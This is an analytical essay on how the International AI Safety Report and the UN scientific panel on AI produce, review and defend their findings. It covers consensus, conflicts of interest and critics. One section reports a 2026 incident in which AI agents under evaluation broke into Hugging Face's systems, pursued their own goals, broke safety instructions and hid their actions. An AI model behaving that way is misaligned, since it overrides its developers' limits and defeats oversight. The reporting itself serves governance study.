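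Bengio and colleagues mark such sources with an asterisk. A reference gets an asterisk if an AI company published it or employs more than half of its authors. This helps readers quickly see how much of a paragraph depends on developers. The marking is incomplete, though. The paper on AlphaFold 3, a model from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs that predicts the structure of molecules, has no asterisk. Asterisks also can't show what a company chose not to publish, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that developers have incentives to withhold important information.

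### Speed and political commitment

Chair-led drafting is fast. The 2025 report came out eight weeks after its writers stopped work. The 2026 report came out on 3 February and covered evidence published before December 2025, a much shorter gap than the climate panel's six months. Bengio could also add his note on o3 without calling a meeting, whereas under line-by-line approval governments would have had to agree on it first.

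The drawback is that governments have committed themselves to very little. Each edition carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the governments that supported it. Panel members are supposed to promote the findings at home, and some governments do publicise them, though this does not amount to agreeing with them. Australia's industry department, for instance, has a page on the 2026 report that names the country's panel member and four Australian organisations that contributed.

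Knott, in *A summary of what's in the 2025 International AI Safety Report*, told a university audience in New Zealand that the 2025 report was meant to inform the discussions at the Paris AI summit but did not. This is one computer scientist's judgement, but it suggests that even when a report is produced quickly enough for a meeting, the participants may want to discuss something else.

The American refusal did not delay the report, because Bengio's rules did not require American consent to the text. Under a consensus rule, the United States could have held up publication or demanded deletions. But the report came out without the support of the government best placed to act on it. A different procedure might not have helped, because a government that is leaving international bodies could have weakened the text and then left anyway.

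The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise for the UN's panel, intended to encourage political support. An advisory council could add notes of dissent, and could change the wording of the annual report if two-thirds of its members approved each amendment. The council would aim for consensus on the final text but could approve it by the same majority.

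If the AI Safety Report's 33-member panel of 2025 had worked this way, any 22 members could have rewritten or deleted a sentence, but no single country could have. Governments might take more responsibility for a text they had voted on, but a large majority of them could also overrule the scientists, which the current rules prevent. Printing dissenting views is less risky, and panel members already have that option.

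### What outsiders cannot check

The reports name their reviewers but do not include the review comments or the writers' replies, and the rules do not require anyone to publish them. People used the climate panel's review files to trace the Himalayan glacier error to objections that the authors had mishandled. If the AI Safety Report's writers made the same kind of mistake, outsiders could find the error but could not tell whether a reviewer had pointed it out.

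It is also unclear which rules applied to the 2026 report. The published procedures cover only the interim report and the first full one, and state that they should be reviewed and updated before any further reports. In July 2025, while the next edition was under way, the UK government web page that hosts the procedures, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), recorded an update to the list of panel members but not to the procedures. The 2026 report briefly describes its review process but does not mention how the chair settles disputes or whether panel members could still have their dissent printed.

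Readers can see only some of the contributors' interests. The rules call for openness about them, and the credits give each person's employer and show that one senior adviser, Pascale Fung, contributed before she joined Meta. But the credits do not list shareholdings, consulting work or research grants, so readers could not tell from them whether a professor had a large stake in an AI company.

The secretariat could publish the comments and replies a few months after each edition, as the climate panel does, without slowing the writing. Some reviewers might then be less frank, especially companies that discuss unreleased products, so the secretariat could let them mark passages as confidential. Publishing governments' comments would matter most. The United States commented on drafts of the 2026 report before it declined to sign, and outsiders cannot tell whether the writers changed anything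 at its request.

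## The United Nations AI panel in its first year

The UN AI panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, four months after its members first met. Bengio helped lead both this report and the 2026 AI Safety Report. The AI Safety Report credits more than 100 outside people and organisations as reviewers, but the UN panel's report credits none. The panel has since issued a brief on a serious incident involving AI agents. Critics have questioned the panel's methods, its funding and its members' interests.

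### The appointment and the objections to it

The open call for members ran for five weeks in the autumn of 2025 and drew about 65 applications for every seat. The Secretary-General chose 40 people, and in February 2026 the General Assembly voted on them as a single list, so governments could not reject individual nominees. Ukraine, which supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, abstained from the vote.

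The United States had asked for the vote. Its representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' account of the meeting. She said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" new technology. The panel can't regulate anything, so this objection applies more to what governments might do with its findings. Mexico and the Group of 77 regretted that there had been a vote. In the recorded statements, no one challenged the panel members' scientific qualifications.

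Some governments also told the new members what they hoped the panel's reports would cover. China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building, or helping countries develop their own skills and infrastructure, as a "core issue". The July report has a section on countries' capacity to influence how AI develops, though members from developing countries may well have wanted one anyway.

### From the first meeting to the July report

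*Putting humans at the centre* (Lennon and Mohamed, 2026) reported in April that the panel was still preparing its first in-person meeting, which Spain had offered to host. By the time the panel's report was ready, the unpaid members had held that three-day meeting and more than 60 others online. They did this in about three months, averaging four or five online meetings a week.

The report credits nine rapporteurs from five UN bodies, along with three people from the United Nations University who supported the editing and drafting. Those three answer to the panel on content and to the university on administrative matters. The credits do not explain what the rapporteurs did, such as whether they took notes or wrote passages.

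Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that UN agencies compete for mandates and donors. He says governments did not want to entrust the panel's secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on all the UN bodies that work on AI. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other agencies. According to the United Nations' FAQ, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work.

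The Secretary-General presented the report five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French, which limits who can check the details. The panel warns in the report that research on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings. In a press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) promised its first "comprehensive report" for 2027.

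### No sign of external review

The panel calls the July report a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", which means that consultation comes after publication. In describing how it prepared the report, the panel mentions only its members' own meetings. It can consult experts informally, so outsiders may have read a draft, but readers would have no way to find out whom the panel asked or what those people objected to.

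The published text also contains slips that a careful outside reader would probably have noticed. Several facts appear in two versions.

| Subject | One passage | Another passage |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of work | Over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945 | About 60% of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940 |
| Deepfakes | 99% of deepfake videos target women and girls | Women are the vast majority of targets in deepfake pornography |
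| Romania's annulled presidential election | The first such case in history | The first such decision in European history |

In the disclaimer, the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous". None of these slips overturns a main finding, and they are weak evidence about the process, since the climate panel's glacier error remained after a large review. But someone who knew the sources could have corrected the errors in minutes.

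### What "broad consensus" covers

The panel says its mandate is to document both scientific consensus and disagreement. According to the disclaimer, the report represents "a broad consensus among its members" and nobody "is expected to endorse every single point". In the philosophers' terms, the members have accepted the text without each necessarily believing all of it.

The report does not define "broad". The word could describe a text that 39 members fully support or one that 15 members have serious doubts about. The report contains no minority views, and the panel did not adopt confidence language like the climate panel's, so readers can't easily tell a well-supported finding from a tentative one.

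The panel lists seven subjects on which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions": productivity, jobs, chemical and biological misuse, environmental harm, the supply chain, the effectiveness of governance, and AI's effects on individuals and societies. The list is useful to research funders, but it does not show where the panel's 40 members disagree, because they could all agree that the evidence on a subject is thin.

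### Growth and jobs

Productivity is one of the better-explained gaps. Researchers have measured gains from AI on particular tasks, but the panel concludes that nobody can yet say whether these will add up to gains for whole economies. It presents a wide range of estimates:

- Cautious forecasters expect AI to add less than 1% over ten years to total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.
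- Others expect gross domestic product to be 5% to 7% higher over the same period.
- In one scenario in which AI automates everything, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply.

The panel attributes the spread in the forecasts to different assumptions about how quickly firms adopt AI and whether new kinds of task appear. It is harder to find out who holds each view, because most of the forecasters appear only as numbers in the reference list. Readers cannot tell whether any panel member favours one of the forecasts.

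The panel also draws on an expert elicitation with economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters, but it describes the result in two incompatible ways. The main text gives 1.2% a year as AI's contribution to US productivity by 2030, while a footnote gives it as the economists' median forecast for productivity growth from all causes. If AI alone contributed 1.2% a year for ten years, it would raise productivity by about 13%, more than twelve times the cautious estimate. If the figure covers all causes, readers can infer little from it about AI's share.

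That footnote also contains the report's clearest explanation of an expert dispute. Most of the disagreement remained when the experts assumed the same pace of AI progress, so they differed mainly over how the labour market would absorb AI and much less over how capable AI would become. A finance ministry would want to know this, but few officials will look for it in a footnote.

The panel is less careful about jobs. It compares a fall of about 15% in the relative employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI with Danish data that show almost no effect, and treats the difference as evidence that the same technology has different results under different institutions. That may be true, but the panel gives no age group for the Danish result, so the two figures may cover different age groups. If young workers in exposed jobs made up 2% of a country's workforce and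 their employment fell by 15%, total employment would fall by only 0.3%, which would look like almost no effect.

The AI Safety Report had already pointed out that findings of this kind can be compatible. The UN panel also accepts, in its list of gaps, that research does not yet allow a clear conclusion about AI's effects on the labour market. A reader who saw only the earlier passage would think the panel had found an explanation.

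### Deepfakes and elections

The treatment of elections is harder to follow. In its overview of the evidence, the panel refers to documented cases of elections "being heavily influenced by AI-generated deepfakes targeting candidates", with one reference. Fifteen pages later, a longer discussion describes three incidents:

- Automated calls with a cloned voice of a sitting head of state urged people not to vote in a primary election.
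- Test accounts on a social media platform reportedly saw far more content for one presidential candidate than for a rival. The platform disputed this.
- Fake audio of an opposition figure circulated shortly before a parliamentary election.

The panel does not report that any of these incidents changed an election result or estimate how many votes they moved. The incident with the test accounts concerned which content a platform showed people, not deepfakes. The panel adds that "some experts" associate such cases with AI-enabled interference and that others contest this. It does not identify anyone on either side or give their reasons, and readers can recognise only one opponent, the unnamed platform. The opponents might doubt that the material was AI-generated, that many voters saw it, or that it persuaded them, and a government would need a different response in each case.

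The panel states a claim firmly in one place and treats much the same claim as disputed in another. Different people may have written the two passages, though the panel does not say who wrote which. List and Pettit's work on linked judgements suggests that such inconsistency is a risk when a group divides up its chapters.

### The brief on the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York. It covered an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The environment and child safety had been at the top of the panel's July list of possible briefs, but the panel had also promised to cover pressing issues as they arose.

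The main findings appear in a press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026 Incident* (2026). Researchers had long warned that an AI system could escape control if it had a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it and surroundings that allowed it to. The panel concludes that all three were present in the incident. Its immediate lesson is that somebody neglected basic cybersecurity. It is more concerned that the way developers train agents today can leave them pursuing their own goals, breaking safety instructions they understand and hiding what they do.

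The panel leaves open the most important question, whether safeguards designed today will still work once agents can understand and plan around them. It neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable. This separates evidence from forecast more clearly than the July report did on elections. But the same press release includes the unqualified claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". An official who remembers only that claim will think the panel has answered the question.

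The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. In the AI Safety Report, which Bengio also leads, the term applies only if regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. An incident that people eventually stop could meet the UN definition but not the report's. The two bodies could therefore disagree about whether an incident was a loss of control, even if they agreed on the facts.

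The press release doesn't name any outside reviewer or mention whether OpenAI or Hugging Face saw a draft. The panel issued the brief as an "advance unedited version", which in UN practice normally means that the official editors have not finished with the text. The label therefore reveals little about whether anyone checked the science. The press release was evidently rushed, since a quotation from panel member Qinghua Lu includes the same long sentence twice.

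Oweke had noted in June that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Accepting less scrutiny to publish quickly is reasonable, since governments were discussing the incident that week. But the brief contains claims about why the agents behaved as they did, and specialists could have tested those claims in a few days. The InterAcademy Council managed an outside review of a whole report within four months, and a short brief on one event would need far less time.

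### Rules and consultations by December 2026

The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that by 12 November the panel had "started publishing thematic briefs", but the September brief still appears to be the only one. The panel also does not seem to have published the working rules that Britain requested on the day of the appointments, or opened a public call for comments on the July report.

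Oweke traces the missing rules to the resolution that created the panel. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in the panel's administration and more say in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. They could not agree, so they adopted a vague text. In the climate and biodiversity panels, all member governments jointly set the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and decisions. In the UN AI panel, by Oweke's account, the co-chairs and vice-chairs must both write and apply such rules.

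The panel's next deadline is the second Global Dialogue, which meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, about 21 weeks after the start of December. Two eight-week comment periods, as in the climate panel, would take up 16 of those weeks, not counting the time members need to answer the comments. A single shorter round is still possible, but only if it begins early in 2027.

The report will also matter more this time. The Center on International Cooperation says the Dialogue's new co-chairs must get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI before a UN review in September 2027. After the first Dialogue, governments still disagreed about the scope, priorities and institutions of AI governance. They will look for support in the panel's wording, and governments with different positions could cite the same vague sentence.

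### Criticism of the panel's independence

A week after the July report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published the most detailed criticism of it. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the panel does not explain how it weighs evidence, chooses priorities or settles disagreements. In their view, it has smoothed over differences that 40 experts from many fields must have. They quote the panel as conceding in its disclaimer that "no member endorses every point". The panel actually wrote that nobody is *expected* to, so some members may agree with everything. The misquotation does not undermine their main point, which the passages on elections support.

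They also ask whether governments filter the panel's findings or set its agenda. The panel has answered the first question, since it claims full discretion over the report's content and the UN does not approve its findings. It is less clear whether governments set its agenda. In its plans for the coming year, the panel "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States", but it does not explain whether it could refuse one.

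The panel's funding is a further concern. The report thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with origins in technology wealth, for contributions without which the panel could not have done its work. Tucker and colleagues point out that the report doesn't give amounts or conditions, or separate cash from in-kind help. They stress that this is not evidence of capture, but they would like governments to pay into a common pool so that nobody can link one donor to one report.

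Members must disclose their interests, and as UN experts on mission they have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The public can't see the disclosures. Tucker and colleagues compare practice elsewhere:

| Body | What happens to members' declarations |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Anyone can search them in a database |
| World Health Organization | It discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports |
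| Climate panel | A standing committee reviews them in confidence |

They recommend the most open of these for the UN AI panel, together with a committee that can exclude members from work on subjects in which they have a stake. The critics disclosed connections of their own. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and the website that published the article has received money from the Omidyar Network.

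Four of the panel's members work for American technology companies. Some of these companies have faced accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees, according to Oweke. The accusations are not against the four members, but they give readers a reason to ask what those members are free to say.

The most serious allegation came four days after the September brief. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies the panel assesses. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Such ties would not prove that a donor had changed any finding, and a panel protecting OpenAI would be unlikely to publish a brief that warns about OpenAI's agents. But some critics think alarming findings also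 help the industry. If both mild and severe conclusions can look like signs of influence, nobody can tell from the reports alone whether donors influenced them, and the panel would do better to publish the declarations.

### Criticism of its evidence and priorities

Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel warns that AI companies mostly test their own products, yet relies on those companies, or organisations close to them, for evidence about what AI can do. Its long discussion of AI's ability to find software flaws, for example, depends heavily on material from Anthropic about its own model. The AI Safety Report marks such sources with an asterisk, but the UN panel does not. Leaving out developers' evidence would be worse, because nobody else has tested some of these models, but the panel could say which claims rely only on a company's own evidence.

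They also complain that the report gives most prominence to advanced AI and catastrophic risk and covers existing harms and inequalities in little depth. The report's structure does not support this very well, since five of the eight sections in its overview of the evidence deal with unequal development, countries' capacity, local conditions, the information people receive, or human rights. Their question about how the panel ranked its subjects is stronger, because the panel gives no method. A reader can't tell whether a topic is prominent because of the evidence or because a prominent member works on it.

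Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, focuses on how AI is defined. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives" and is "designed" to operate with some autonomy. The OECD dropped both terms in 2023, but the European Union's AI Act restored the idea of design in 2024. The UN panel's definition mentions neither designers nor objectives and describes AI as "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio fears that policies based on this wording will overlook the people who make and train the systems. Salvaggio also connects the wording to Bengio's warnings about existential risk, and regards those warnings as free advertising for the industry.

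The textual comparison is sound, but the conclusion goes too far. As Salvaggio acknowledges, the panel also writes that design and deployment decisions are the primary drivers of harm, and it insists elsewhere that AI's power to persuade is "engineered, not inevitable". The weakness is in the definition, which matters because other bodies tend to copy definitions without the surrounding text. The link to Bengio is a guess. A phrase such as "broadly speaking" could just as easily have come from 40 people looking for words nobody would oppose. Published drafts would show which explanation is right.

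Other critics dispute the remedies. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* argues that a country can build its own data centres and still depend on American chips, cloud services and models. It criticises a global AI fund as the panel's answer to this dependence, though the panel wrote only that such a fund "may help". Even so, the objection raises a real problem, because the panel's mandate bars it from prescribing policy. The panel wrote favourably of a fund proposed by the UN Secretary-General, called a UN-based forum "one promising option" and named the "most urgent governance shift required" in dealing with persuasive AI. These are judgements about what governments should do, and members who agree on the evidence could easily disagree about them.

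### Oxford's design and the panel that governments built

In May 2025, while governments were still negotiating the panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed a more open way of working that might address some of these problems. Each working group would publish a report and update it six months later, both as preliminary drafts, and the experts would build the annual report from these.

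| | Oxford's proposal | The UN AI panel so far |
|---|---|---|
| Regular output | A report and an update from each working group, and one annual report | One preliminary report covering seven domains |
| Urgent subjects | Special reports from working groups | One thematic brief |
| First public version | A draft that one working group has approved | A text that represents the whole panel's broad consensus |
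| Dissent | An advisory council can add notes | A general disclaimer |
| Government influence on the text | The council can amend it by a two-thirds vote | None |

The biggest practical difference is when outsiders first see the text. Under Oxford's plan, an economist could have questioned the productivity figure while it was still in one group's draft. In July the panel published the figure with the standing of an agreed report, so its 40 members probably now find it awkward to correct. The word "preliminary" and their promise to update the report during the year leave them some room to do so.

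Oxford's plan would have placed a heavy burden on the panel's members, who were already meeting online almost every working day before July. With one working group for each of the panel's seven domains, they would have had to produce 14 group documents a year as well as the annual report. The plan would also have let a large majority on the council rewrite the scientists' text. The panel could adopt the plan's public drafts but not its council. It would not need governments' permission, because the resolution already lets it form working groups and consult outside experts.
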